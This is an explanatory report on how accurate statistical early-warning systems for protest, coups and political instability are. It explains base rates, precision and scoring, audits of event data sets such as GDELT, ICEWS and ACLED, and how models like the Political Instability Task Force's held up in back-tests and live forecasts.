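# How Accurate Are Statistical Early-Warning Systems for Protest and Civil Unrest?

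## What these systems predict and how accuracy is measured

Statistical early-warning systems for unrest are computer models that estimate how likely a protest, uprising, coup or government breakdown is in a given place over a given period. They draw mostly on public material, including event data (records of who did what to whom, where and when, which people or software code mainly from news reports), social media posts, web searches, and country-level data such as infant mortality and regime type. Governments have funded much of the work. The US Central Intelligence Agency has funded the Political Instability Task Force, a group of mostly academic researchers who model state breakdown. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded EMBERS, which began emailing automatic protest warnings for Latin America in November 2012. Other systems have humanitarian aims, such as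 the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's yearly ranking of countries by their risk of mass killing.

Developers of these systems often report accuracy of 80% or more. The value of such a figure depends on which event the model predicts and how often that event happens.

### Four different targets

These systems most often try to predict everyday protest. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) defines civil unrest as an event in which people protest against the government or another large organisation about specific policies, issues or situations. A wage strike or a march against a pipeline can count. A gang stopping buses to extort money from their owners does not, but a march the next day against the government's failure to control the gang does. This definition includes hundreds of events a month across the countries EMBERS covered, many of them close to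 routine, so *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) treats unrest that recurs with some regularity separately from rare or significant events.

A mass uprising is a campaign to remove a government or remake the political order. The most widely used list of such campaigns, the academic data set NAVCO, includes a campaign only if at least 1,000 people take part, it lasts at least a week and its participants publicly state such an aim. Some uprisings begin with smaller aims. The Egyptian protests of January 2011 started as a demonstration against police brutality, so a model could have correctly predicted a protest in Cairo that week without predicting the uprising.

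Powell and Thyne, two political scientists who keep a running list of coups, count illegal and open attempts by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. They code an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so when they added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they left its outcome open for a week. Other lists are broader. The *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois's Cline Center, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, including 281 conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne exclude because nobody acted openly.

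"Instability" is the loosest of the four terms. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010), which presents the Task Force's main published model, uses it to cover civil war, adverse regime change, and genocide or the mass killing of political opponents. A civil war must cause at least 1,000 deaths overall and 100 a year. Adverse regime change means the collapse of central authority, a radical revolutionary takeover, the violent or contested break-up of a state, or a shift towards autocracy of six or more points within three years on a 21-point scale of democracy. About half of the 141 episodes identified between 1955 and 2003 combined several of these. The Holocaust Museum's project forecasts only mass killing, which The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* describes as armed groups killing at least 1,000 non-combatants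 within a year because of their group identity.

These categories overlap, and they leave out some major uprisings. A bloodless coup against an elected government, for example, is also an adverse regime change. The Task Force's rules don't count a mass uprising as instability if it brings democracy with fewer than 1,000 deaths, which excludes several of the transitions from communism in Eastern Europe. Czechoslovakia's 1989 revolution is the kind of event a protest forecaster would most want to predict, but if a model of instability had warned of it, the warning would have counted as a false alarm.

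### Units of prediction and base rates

A forecast also needs a unit, such as a country in a given year, a country in a given month, or a city on a given day. The choice of unit probably affects the difficulty more than any choice of algorithm. Suppose a city sees a protest on one day in ten, at random. The chance of at least one protest in a 30-day month is then about 96%, so anybody can forecast a protest next month without a model. Predicting the day is much harder, and that is the forecast a police chief or a shopkeeper would care about.

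The base rate is the share of cases in which an event occurs, and it can fall when the same region is divided into smaller areas. In *Listening to the Digital Pulse of Dissent*, a working paper from the Bundeswehr university in Munich, Oswald (2026) found at least one security-related incident in 62% of country-months in Africa, but in only 18% of province-months.

Accuracy scores also depend on whether a model has to predict the onset of an episode or only its presence. A country in a civil war this year will probably be in one next year, so a model can score well by repeating the previous year's outcome. Goldstone and colleagues avoid this by leaving out countries with ongoing conflict. Onsets are also rarer than ongoing episodes. Mass nonviolent campaigns were under way in roughly 6% of country-years between 1995 and 2013, but new ones began in only about 2% of country-years between 1955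 and 2013.

| Event | Unit and period | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Onset of instability | Country-years, 1995–2004 | 1.7% (21 of 1,246) |
| Onset of a mass nonviolent campaign | Country-years, 1955–2013 | About 2% |
| Coup attempt | Country-years since 1950 | About 4% (491 attempts in over 12,000) |
| Pro-government protest | Country-months, 93 autocracies | 5–7% |
| Anti-government protest | Country-months, 93 autocracies | 25–30% |
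| Significant antigovernment protest | Worldwide, twelve months to 9 September 2026 | Over 107 protests, in more than 57 countries |

The instability figure comes from Goldstone and colleagues, and the two figures for protest in autocracies come from Oswald. The coup figure comes from *coups and regimes*, an online analysis of Powell and Thyne's list. It slightly overstates the share of country-years with a coup because some countries had two attempts in one year. A forecaster who used the Cline Center's broader list would have more than twice as many events to predict.

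The last row is the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Protest Tracker*, a Washington research institute's list of the most significant antigovernment protests. Its 57 countries are nearly three in ten of the world's total. For calendar 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported new demonstrations in more than seventy countries, so the count depends heavily on the period covered and perhaps on what its staff treat as new. The contrast with EMBERS is larger. Both count "protests", but Carnegie lists about a hundred a year for the whole world, while the EMBERS record holds hundreds a month for part of Latin America.

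An average base rate can hide large differences between cities. *Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data* (Kallus, 2014) used news reports and Twitter to predict significant protests in a set of cities. Only 6% of the cases were positive, but Cairo accounted for 40% of the positive cases in the test period, while Khartoum had none. The test score therefore depends largely on how well the system performed in Cairo.

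### Scoring the warnings

A hypothetical model covers one city for 1,000 days, with protests on 50 of them. It issues warnings for 100 days, and protests take place on 40 of those. That leaves 60 false alarms, 10 missed protest days and 890 days with neither a warning nor a protest. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build the standard measures from these four counts in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, a statistics paper about weather forecasts.

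Recall is the share of actual events that the model warned of (40 of 50, or 80%). Precision is the share of warnings that came true (40 of 100, or 40%). The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet cases that the model wrongly flagged (60 of 950, or 6.3%). People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of warnings that were false, which is 60% in this example, and a press release could use "false alarms" for either number.

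Plain accuracy, the share of all days the model got right, is 930 of 1,000, or 93%, which is lower than the 95% a model would have scored by never warning of anything.

A model therefore needs a baseline, a simple rule that it must beat to be useful. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared EMBERS with a rule that issued alerts at the rate at which events had occurred over the previous three months. If a city had protests on 30 of the last 90 days, a rule of this kind gives each coming day a 33% chance of a protest. If a system that uses millions of tweets does no better, the tweets have not made its predictions more accurate than the baseline.

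Most models produce a score for each case, and somebody then picks the threshold above which a score becomes a warning. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well the scores rank events above quiet cases, without depending on a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen event case has a higher score than a randomly chosen quiet case. If two protest days score 0.9 and 0.4, and three quiet days score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the protest day scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a protest day and a quiet day, so the AUC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

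AUC ignores the base rate, which is convenient for researchers but can mislead people who rely on the forecasts. If each quiet day in the example appeared ten times, the AUC would still be 0.83, but there would be ten times as many false alarms at any threshold. For rare events, many forecasters therefore prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at each threshold. At its far end, where the model warns about everything, recall is 100% and precision equals the base rate. Pic and colleagues note that a forecast that beats another at every point on either the ROC curve, which AUC summarizes, or the precision-recall curve also does so on the other, but that the two curves can give quite different visual impressions when events are rare. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), a paper on forecasting armed conflict, uses the precision-recall curve as its main measure and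 also reports AUC.

When a forecast is a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none). A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the protest takes place and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, but the base rate distorts this measure too. Giving every country a 1.7% chance of instability every year would score about 0.017, which looks nearly perfect, so a system's score is meaningful only as an improvement on that baseline. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reverse the scale so that 1 is best, and they average only over the warnings EMBERS issued, so protests it gave no warning of don't lower the score.

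*Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (Chenoweth and Ulfelder, 2015) used a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If an uprising occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance loses 2.3 points, and one who gave it a 1% chance loses 4.6.

Definitions of lead time vary. For EMBERS, it is the number of days between the warning and the first newspaper report of the event. If a protest takes place on 8 June and a newspaper first reports it on 10 June, a warning sent on 1 June has a lead time of nine days, although the protest was only seven days away. A warning sent on 9 June would also count, with a lead time of one day, although the protest was already over. The two-year lead in Goldstone and colleagues' work is the gap between the year the country statistics describe and the year of the onset.

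Accuracy scores also depend on what counts as a hit. Under the looser of the EMBERS matching rules, a warning could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date. The stricter rule also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 kilometres of each other. Loosening such a rule raises both recall and precision without any change in the forecasts.

### What the base rate does to precision

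Recall and the false-alarm rate describe how a model treats events and quiet cases separately. To get from there to precision, which is what a person holding a warning wants to know, one more number has to enter. Let r be recall, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, and take N cases. There are b·N events, and the model catches r·b·N of them. There are (1 − b)·N quiet cases, and the model wrongly flags f·(1 − b)·N. Precision is the correct warnings over all warnings, and N cancels:

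precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Pic and colleagues give the same formula. The following example applies the same model, with 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, to 10,000 cases of three different kinds.

| Base rate | Events | Correct warnings | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |
| 1.7% | 170 | 136 | 1,966 | 6.5% |

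In all three rows, the model correctly classifies 80% of events and 80% of quiet cases, so its overall accuracy is 80%. But the share of warnings that are correct falls from four in five in the top row to fewer than one in ten in the bottom row, which uses the actual frequency of instability onsets.

Published systems can score high on accuracy and still have low precision, as the formula predicts. Kallus reports correctly classifying 84.7% of positive cases and 85.7% of negative ones, which average to a "balanced accuracy" of 85.2%. With 6% of cases positive, those figures imply a precision of about 27%. In a test on 1995–2004, the Task Force model, which its builders describe as over 80% accurate, put 251 country-years in its highest-risk fifth, and 18 of them (7%) led to instability.

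Test samples can also differ from the conditions in which people will use the model. When events are rare, researchers often match each one with a few quiet cases. Goldstone and colleagues used three for each onset when they developed their model, which makes the base rate in the sample 25%. At 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, precision in such a sample is 57%. This kind of matching is standard in medical research, but the 57% overstates precision across real countries by a factor of nearly nine because onsets are much rarer there.

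When events are rare, improving precision depends almost entirely on reducing false alarms, and better recall hardly helps. With a base rate of 1.7% and a false-alarm rate still at 20%, a model that caught every onset would have a precision of only 8%. For half of its warnings to be correct, a model with 80% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%.

A warning with low precision can still be informative, though. In the bottom row, a flagged country has a 6.5% risk and an unflagged one about 0.4%, a ratio of 15 to 1. The Holocaust Museum's figures have to be read the same way. The Early Warning Project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* treats the 30 top-ranked countries as high-risk, and in the 2025–26 ranking India stood fourth out of 168, with an estimated 7.5% chance of a mass killing. By the model's estimate, India is at far higher risk than most countries but still very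 likely to get through the period without one.

### Back-tests and live forecasts

In a back-test, researchers score a model on past events that they kept out of its training data. Goldstone and colleagues did this carefully with the Task Force model. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they re-estimated the model using only data from earlier years, ranked all eligible countries by risk, and compared the rankings with what happened. Hindsight can still affect the results. The team had chosen the model's four variables after searching data that ran to 2003, so an analyst in 1994 would not have known to pick them. Official statistics such as GDP also arrive late, as Oswald points out, so a back-test can use figures that nobody had at the time.

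Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that a leading instability model performed relatively poorly in more recent years, and concluded that the drivers of instability change over time.

A live forecast is recorded before the event and scored afterwards. EMBERS emailed its warnings as it generated them, and the date of each email was the date of the forecast. Every month, analysts at MITRE, a non-profit contractor, scored the warnings against a list of protests they had compiled from newspapers without the involvement of the system's builders. Because live forecasts can't benefit from hindsight, their results deserve more weight than back-tests of the same size.

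Instability began in about two countries a year during the Political Instability Task Force's test decade, so a five-year live trial would yield around ten onsets. If a model caught eight of the ten, its true recall (the share of onsets it catches) could plausibly lie anywhere from 44% to 97%. Everyday protest is common enough that a few months of live forecasts can show a good deal about a model's accuracy. The weakness of these tests is the list of events used for scoring. If no newspaper on the analysts' list reports a protest, a correct warning of it is counted as a false alarm.

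## Audits of the event data against independent records

Forecasters use lists of past events to train a model and later to score its forecasts. Many take these lists from a few large data sets.

Software alone produces the biggest event datasets. GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone) is a free, near-live feed with records going back to 1979. ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System) began at DARPA, the US military's research agency, as a tool for warning officials of crises abroad. Other datasets rely more on people. At ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), a monitoring organisation, researchers code events and check them in several stages. SPEED, at the University of Illinois, combines software with human coders. The Gold Standard Report is MITRE's hand-coded list of Latin American protests, which its analysts used to score EMBERS.

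### From a news story to an event record

The program behind GDELT reads one sentence at a time and looks up the subject, verb and object in dictionaries. In an audit of event data published in *Science*, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) give the example of a sentence in which John Kerry complains about Russia's support for Bashar al-Assad. The sentence becomes a record with the US government as actor, "disapprove" as action and the Russian government as target.

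A dictionary misses any phrase that nobody has entered. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) reports that the standard open-source verb dictionary, after more than twenty years of work, had no entries for demanding a policy change or carrying out a roadside bombing. The paper also cites a comparison with human coding of events in Nigeria, in which one dictionary-based data set captured between 0% and 30% of the events, depending on the type. Dictionaries also produce false positives. David Lazer, one of the *Science* auditors, points out in Singer's *Study*, a university news article, that a "protest" in the news may only be a candidate "protesting" a rival's comments.

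Halterman and colleagues built POLECAT, the successor to ICEWS, for the Political Instability Task Force. It uses language models for most of the work that ICEWS did with dictionaries. Its software first discards financial news, ordinary crime and round-ups of several stories, and keeps roughly the first 1,000 characters of each remaining article. It therefore misses a protest that a reporter mentions only in the last paragraph of a long article.

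A classifier then assigns the text to one of 16 event types, such as "protest" or "assault", and smaller classifiers identify the form, such as a riot or a hunger strike. Another model extracts the details by answering questions about the text, such as "Where was the demonstration held?" Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were 0.91 for the place, 0.86 for the actor and 0.73 for the target.

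Next, the software links each name to a Wikipedia article and each place to an entry in a gazetteer. It works out the date from phrases such as "last week". Older systems generally used the day of publication, so they could record an article marking the anniversary of a march as a new march. Locating events is still a weak point. Published figures from a test on hand-coded records of violence in Pakistan imply that, of the events the software could locate, it put only about 60% in the right province. The summaries used in that test often left out the place, so the software might do better with full articles.

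The last step is to remove duplicates, because many newspapers report the same protest. GDELT deletes duplicate records that share a date, actor, target and action, which removes about 20% of its initial records, according to the blog post *Machine coded events data and hand-coded data*. If one newspaper calls the marchers students and another calls them opposition supporters, GDELT keeps both records.

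Even a good classifier can fill a data set with false records when few news stories report the event it is meant to detect. If 2% of news stories report a protest, a classifier that correctly labels 95% of protest stories and 95% of other stories will produce more than twice as many false records as correct ones. POLECAT's builders trained their classifiers on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a ratio that never occurs in real news. Schrodt (2023) acknowledged in his slides *PLOVER Event Data Ontology* that the system, which he had helped to build, produced too many false positives.

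### How many recorded protests were real

Wang and colleagues first tested whether four data sets that all record protests agree with one another.

| Data sets compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDELT and Gold Standard Report | Average correlation, Latin America | 0.22 |
| ICEWS and Gold Standard Report | Average correlation, Latin America | 0.23 |
| ICEWS and GDELT | Average correlation, Latin America | 0.32 |
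| SPEED and GDELT | Protest recorded on the same day | 17.2% |
| SPEED and ICEWS | Agreement on events | 10.3% |

A correlation of 0.22 means that variation in one series accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Some of the disagreement may come from differing aims, since ICEWS was meant for strategic dealings, often between states, and the Gold Standard Report for local issues. Definitions also differ, as *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) shows by comparing the rules of several data sets. ACLED requires at least three participants and excludes labour strikes, while CAMEO, the coding scheme that GDELT and ICEWS share, includes strikes and riots. A dock strike could therefore appear in GDELT but not in ACLED without an error in either.

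The second test checked 344,481 GDELT protest records from before July 2014, all with working links, against their source articles. The auditors removed repeats and stories unlikely to be about a current protest, which left 113,932 records. Their classifier judged 49.5% of these to be actual protests, and a human check of 1,000 records gave a similar share. With all the filters applied, 21% of the working links led to a true protest. Singer presents this as the share of GDELT's reported events that referred to real protests, but the low figure probably also reflects repeats, old news and protests that were only planned. It is a fair measure of how much GDELT overcounts protests, but it probably overstates how often GDELT records one that never happened.

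ICEWS did much better. About 80% of its records that passed a keyword filter were protests, though it also had duplicates, which made up less than a fifth of its records. An earlier human check, reported in Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison*, similarly found ICEWS about 75% accurate. The comparison also concluded that GDELT substantially overstates the number of events and that ICEWS misses some.

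These figures are a decade old, and GDELT has since changed its data format and added sources, but a later audit also found serious problems. In *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues (2022) drew 1,000 GDELT protest events at random from six European countries between 2015 and 2020. Four coders read the articles behind each one and could confirm 448 of the events. Even among events that at least eleven articles mentioned and that a specially trained classifier had accepted, human coders rejected more than two in five.

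The team concluded that the errors were not systematic, which would make comparisons over time and between countries reasonably safe. But it also found that GDELT had placed many Hong Kong protests in the United Kingdom, which is evidence against that conclusion. A forecaster relying on those records could have mistakenly seen a wave of unrest in Britain in 2019.

### Language models as coders

Language models should be much better than dictionaries at telling a demonstration from a politician's complaint, and recent tests mostly support this. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, asked models to sort 1,000 ACLED events each from Nigeria and Cameroon into six categories. Four small general-purpose models matched ACLED's label 62% to 79% of the time, and two models with extra training on 81,104 African events from ACLED reached 94% to 97%. Protests were the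 easiest category. However, adding delegitimizing phrases to a description changed the small models' labels in up to two-thirds of the Cameroon cases.

The models in this test read ACLED's short notes, which a researcher had condensed from the news. Every note described a real event, so the test couldn't measure how often a model would detect a protest in an article that didn't report one, which was GDELT's main failing. The test also left out the largest models, which are considerably more capable.

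*Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) comes closer to a full audit, though it covers relations between states rather than unrest. A language model built its event database. Human coders independently researched the same events, and their yearly scores correlated at 0.80 with the model's and 0.76 with each other's. Before seeing the model's answers, the coders chose the same broad category as the model 79% of the time. But the sample excluded pairs of countries with no recorded events in a given year, so it provides little evidence about what the database misses.

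Human coding is an uncertain benchmark too. In *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events from Text* (2022), a workshop report, researchers from the Cline Center, where SPEED originated, complained that developers often treat human "gold standards" as valid without testing them. Several teams have tested software against a large hand-coded record of violence in Pakistan that has only one human label per event. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) notes that nobody can therefore measure how closely the original coders agreed.

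Using simulations, Halterman and Keith show that even a more accurate model will give biased totals if its instructions don't specify whether a strike or a riot counts as a protest.

### Protests that never reach the data

All of these data sets, including those coded by people, depend largely on someone reporting the event. For *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*, Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues (2023) interviewed journalists about what they leave out. Two said their organisations typically didn't cover a protest unless thousands of people took part. Others said editors lose interest in long campaigns and in places where people protest all the time. A protest movement can therefore appear less often in the data even if its crowds stay the same size.

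The team also paid seven freelance journalists in five countries to report every incident of violence or unrest they heard about, whether or not a newspaper would want it. ACLED was missing 61% to 76% of the incidents they reported from Pakistan and 22% to 50% of those from Mozambique. For social unrest alone, it was missing 50% to 60% of the incidents in Peru and about a third in Zimbabwe. These samples are small (the Zimbabwean journalists reported 31 incidents in all), but ACLED is among the most careful of the data sets, and nobody has suggested that GDELT's volume makes up for such gaps.

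Governments cause some of the underreporting. One journalist in Pakistan blamed army restrictions for the lack of reporting on militant attacks, and Shaver and colleagues point to internet shutdowns, such as the one that probably followed the 2022 protests in Iran. The countries that suppress news of protest the most are often the ones that early-warning systems most need to cover.

Funding cuts have widened the gaps. When the US government froze and then cut its foreign aid in early 2025, many local media outlets and monitoring groups reduced their work or closed. ACLED's *The Raleigh Report* (2025) gave a very early estimate that reported conflict events had fallen by at least 5% worldwide, and warned that in extreme cases a country could lose half of its usual information. In Nigeria, ACLED lost a partner that had supplied about 20% of its events there. It built local networks to replace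 that partner and published the missing months in March 2026. In June 2025, ACLED lost a partner that had supplied about 65% of its events in Benin, and it lists that gap as still open.

Machine Learning for Peace's *Civic Space* tracked protest and repression in 65 developing countries and published forecasts. It lost its US funding in February 2025, and its data end in November 2024. The public ICEWS data stopped in March 2023, and POLECAT replaced them the next month. The *POLECAT Documentation* describes weekly releases from more than 1,000 sources in seven languages.

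### What bad records do to a forecast

A model trained on news reports predicts reported unrest. Adding sources to a data set makes unrest appear to rise. In Somalia, a new local network increased the number of events ACLED recorded each week by about half in mid-2025. Losing sources, as happened in Benin, makes unrest appear to fall, so the model lowers its forecast. The lower forecast will then appear accurate, because the unreported events are also missing from the data used to score it.

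Errors in event data can lower the score of an accurate forecast. Suppose a city has 50 protest days, and the data set records protests on 30 of them and on 20 days when none occurred. A forecast that named exactly the 50 real days would score 60% for both recall and precision. Errors that repeat can also inflate a model's score. If GDELT had kept assigning Hong Kong's protests to Britain for months, a model that predicted continued unrest in Britain would have scored well.

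Late additions also cause a problem for back-tests. In November 2024, ACLED added more than 15,000 events in Myanmar, going back to 2018, from a single news outlet. A researcher who now tests a model on 2021 data gives it information that no forecaster had at the time.

### Large waves and single events

GDELT's defenders argue that the counts can be useful even when many individual records are wrong, because errors that stay fairly constant raise the whole series without hiding a surge. The GDELT Project's *Mapping Global Protest Trends 1979-2019 Through One Billion News Articles* uses the share of news coverage that mentions a protest instead of the number of events, which reduces the effect of GDELT's growing list of sources.

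Evidence from the Arab Spring provides some support for GDELT's accuracy. *Machine coded events data and hand-coded data* shows that GDELT's protest share for Egypt rose sharply around the major events there and did not rise when Tunisia's president fled. In five North African countries, days with more GDELT protests also tended to have higher turnout in the hand-coded Social Conflict in Africa Dataset. The 2016 audit by Wang and colleagues also provides some support. It found that both GDELT and ICEWS captured Venezuela's surge of protests in early 2014, and that data sets agreed more closely when compared by week or month instead of by day.

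GDELT's records are therefore better suited to forecasting a country's level of unrest next month than a protest in a given city on a given day. Even at the national level, the same blog post shows GDELT recording protests almost every day in the United Arab Emirates, which had very little unrest. The hand-coded African data set is also a limited check on GDELT. As a reader pointed out under the post, it draws on the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse, so a protest that the news agencies ignored could easily be missing from both data sets.

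## Models of country-level instability tested on past data

Forecasts for a whole country and year rely mainly on official statistics and experts' ratings of governments. They depend less on news reports than forecasts of individual protests do, so errors like GDELT's affect them less. The Political Instability Task Force published the best-known model of this kind in 2010.

### The Task Force model

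The model by Goldstone and colleagues estimates a country's risk of instability two years ahead from its type of government, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. They had expected to need many more variables, but the others they tried, including inequality, inflation, ethnic diversity and oil exports, were not statistically significant once these four were in the model.

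| Condition | Compared with | Odds of an onset multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile | 25th percentile | 6.6 |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring states | Fewer than four | 22.0 |
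| State-led discrimination | None | 1.9 |

A partial democracy with factionalism holds competitive elections, but rival blocs treat politics as winner-takes-all, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup. The estimate for these countries is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.5 to 101.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that experts consider low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, when they rate a country as factional, so the model may partly use existing violence to predict later violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and civil violence. The effect of regime type hardly changed, although it should have shrunk if the rating were only a proxy for unrest. This result doesn't rule out hindsight bias, because experts who rate a country years afterwards know what happened there.

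To build the model, the team matched 117 onsets of instability with 351 stable cases from the same regions and years. For example, for an onset in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, it drew three countries from the region that had been stable from 1965 to 1971 and compared all four using data from 1967. It then set the model's threshold so that the error rates for onsets and stable cases were about equal. The model correctly classified 80.3% of onsets and 81.8% of stable cases. A model using the variables from James Fearon and David Laitin's leading study of civil war was about 71% accurate on nearly the same cases. Neural networks did not do substantially better than the team's four-variable model.

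Accuracy fell only to 75% when the team used data from four years before the onset. The model therefore seems much better at identifying countries with lasting weaknesses than at detecting when a particular crisis is approaching.

### The test on 1995–2004

When Goldstone and colleagues tested the model on all eligible countries, they counted the riskiest fifth as predictions of instability.

| | Instability began | Stayed stable | Total |
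|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk fifth | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Other four fifths | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model flagged 86% of the onsets and correctly left 81% of the stable cases unflagged, but only 7% of its warnings came true. In an average year it flagged about 25 countries, and instability began in about two of them.

In the matched sample, 87% of the cases in the highest-risk tenth led to instability. In the full test, only 14 of the roughly 125 country-years in the highest-risk tenth did (11%). Most of the gap comes from the number of onsets available. The matched sample had 117 onsets and only about 47 cases in its top tenth, so a perfect model could have scored 100%. The full data had only 21 onsets, so even a perfect model could have reached only 17%. The stable cases in the matched sample were also unusually clear, because a country qualified only if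 it had been stable for several years before and after. The full test included countries that had only recently come out of a crisis.

Some of the false alarms were probably early warnings. If an 11% annual risk stayed constant, a country would have a 45% chance of an onset within five years and a 70% chance within ten. Goldstone and colleagues estimate very similar chances for countries that enter the top tenth, almost half within five years and nearly 70% within ten. Such a list could help an aid agency decide where to work over the next decade, but its timing is too imprecise to help an embassy decide when to evacuate its staff.

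### The decline after 2004

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the model's accuracy varied substantially over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the decade of the published test, and was relatively poor in later years. Forecasters who relied on that test would therefore have overestimated the model's later accuracy.

Some of the decline may be due to chance. The published test included only 21 onsets, so the model's true recall could plausibly have been between 64% and 97%.

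Bowlsby and colleagues found that the decline was not simply due to the Arab uprisings. The uprisings are the most obvious explanation because they began in autocracies, and the model treats full autocracy as the safest type of government.

Another possibility is that the original researchers fitted the model too closely to the data they used to choose its variables, which ran to 2003. However, only 20 of the 117 onsets used to build the model came from 1995–2003, so over-fitting should have inflated its accuracy in earlier decades at least as much, yet its accuracy peaked in 1995–2004. Four onsets that the team added to its list after choosing the variables (Guinea in 2000, and Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004) also provide a small piece of evidence against over-fitting, because the model had put three of them in the top fifth.

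Bowlsby and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the causes of instability. They found similar problems in Chenoweth and Ulfelder's model of nonviolent uprisings and in a 2013 model of armed conflict by Håvard Hegre and colleagues. Because these models use different variables, a flaw in one of them is unlikely to explain why they all weakened. The evidence on the conflict model is mixed. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* compared its published forecasts with events in 2010–2018 and judged them reasonably accurate, although they missed some important regional shifts and did worse on low-level conflict than on major wars. That model also forecasts the continuation of existing conflicts, which is easier than forecasting new ones.

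The most likely explanation is that the causes of instability changed, and that the change looks larger than it was because the published test covered a decade that suited the model unusually well.

Fearon and Laitin's model of civil war also did poorly on new data. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, estimated it on data up to 1999 and used it to forecast 2000–2009. At a 10% threshold, it caught 15 of the 33 onsets and gave 256 false alarms, a precision of about 5%. Its AUC was 0.65. Its Brier score was 0.029, worse than the roughly 0.025 from assigning every country the average risk every year. The poor results were partly due to the design of the test, which added up each country's risk from year to year until a war began and so predicted 81 onsets in total. Fearon and Laitin also built the model to explain civil wars and never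 offered it as a forecasting tool.

### A simpler model

The Task Force model's ratings of state-led discrimination have not been updated since 2009, according to *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021), so nobody can run the original model on current data. The lack of updates probably contributed little to the decline, since discrimination had the weakest effect of the four variables.

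Baillie and colleagues therefore built a replacement from data that other organisations update regularly. They added variables one at a time from a long list of candidates until the forecasts stopped improving. This left them with three variables: type of government, infant mortality and years since the last episode of instability. They chose the variables using reference years up to 1999, then tested the models on 2000–2015, which they had not used before.

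Baillie and colleagues' main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a model with no skill is about equal to the base rate. Onsets occurred in 2.0% of country-years, so a model with no skill would score about 0.02. The one-year model scored 0.108 on the earlier period and 0.078 on the new one, which is still about four times the no-skill score. They take this as evidence that the model isn't over-fitted, because 0.078 lies within the 95% confidence interval from the earlier period. But that interval runs from 0.04 to 0.18, so a score half as high as the original would also have fallen within it.

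The two-year model seems slightly better, scoring 0.084 on the new data. However, it predicts an onset at any time in the next two years, which is a more common event. A version with no variables puts that chance at about 5%, so the two-year model does less than twice as well as one with no skill.

The simple model's forecasts are easy to explain. In 2002 it estimated a 30% chance of instability in the Central African Republic within two years, and the country became unstable in 2003. The estimate would have been 3% for a full democracy with the same infant mortality and history. For Côte d'Ivoire in 2000 the estimate was 10%, mostly because of high infant mortality. A more complex method that could use any of the same candidate variables used 11 on average and scored only 0.038 on the one-year task.

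### ICEWS and forecasts from event data

Country statistics change too slowly to show when a crisis is close, so other researchers have added event data. The largest attempt was the forecasting part of ICEWS. The project's funding was $40 million for 2007–2011, according to slides from Parus Analytics, the consultancy of Philip Schrodt, whose team worked on ICEWS.

*Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)* (O'Brien, 2008), a set of slides, describes the first phase, which DARPA ran as a competition. The teams received data for 1998–2004 on 29 countries in the US Pacific Command's area. They then had to forecast five kinds of crisis six months ahead for 2005–2006, without data on which crises had occurred in those years. The targets were 80% accuracy, 80% recall and 70% precision.

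Only one team, led by the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, passed DARPA's test, in which each team was asked to count its best three categories. The team beat the targets for rebellion, insurgency, and ethnic or religious violence, but not for domestic political crises, the category closest to ordinary unrest, which includes disruptive strikes and clashes between rival supporters.

The scoring was also lenient because a team could avoid making a forecast on the hardest cases. A probability of two-thirds or more counted as a forecast of a crisis, one-third or less counted as a forecast of no crisis, and anything in between counted as no forecast.

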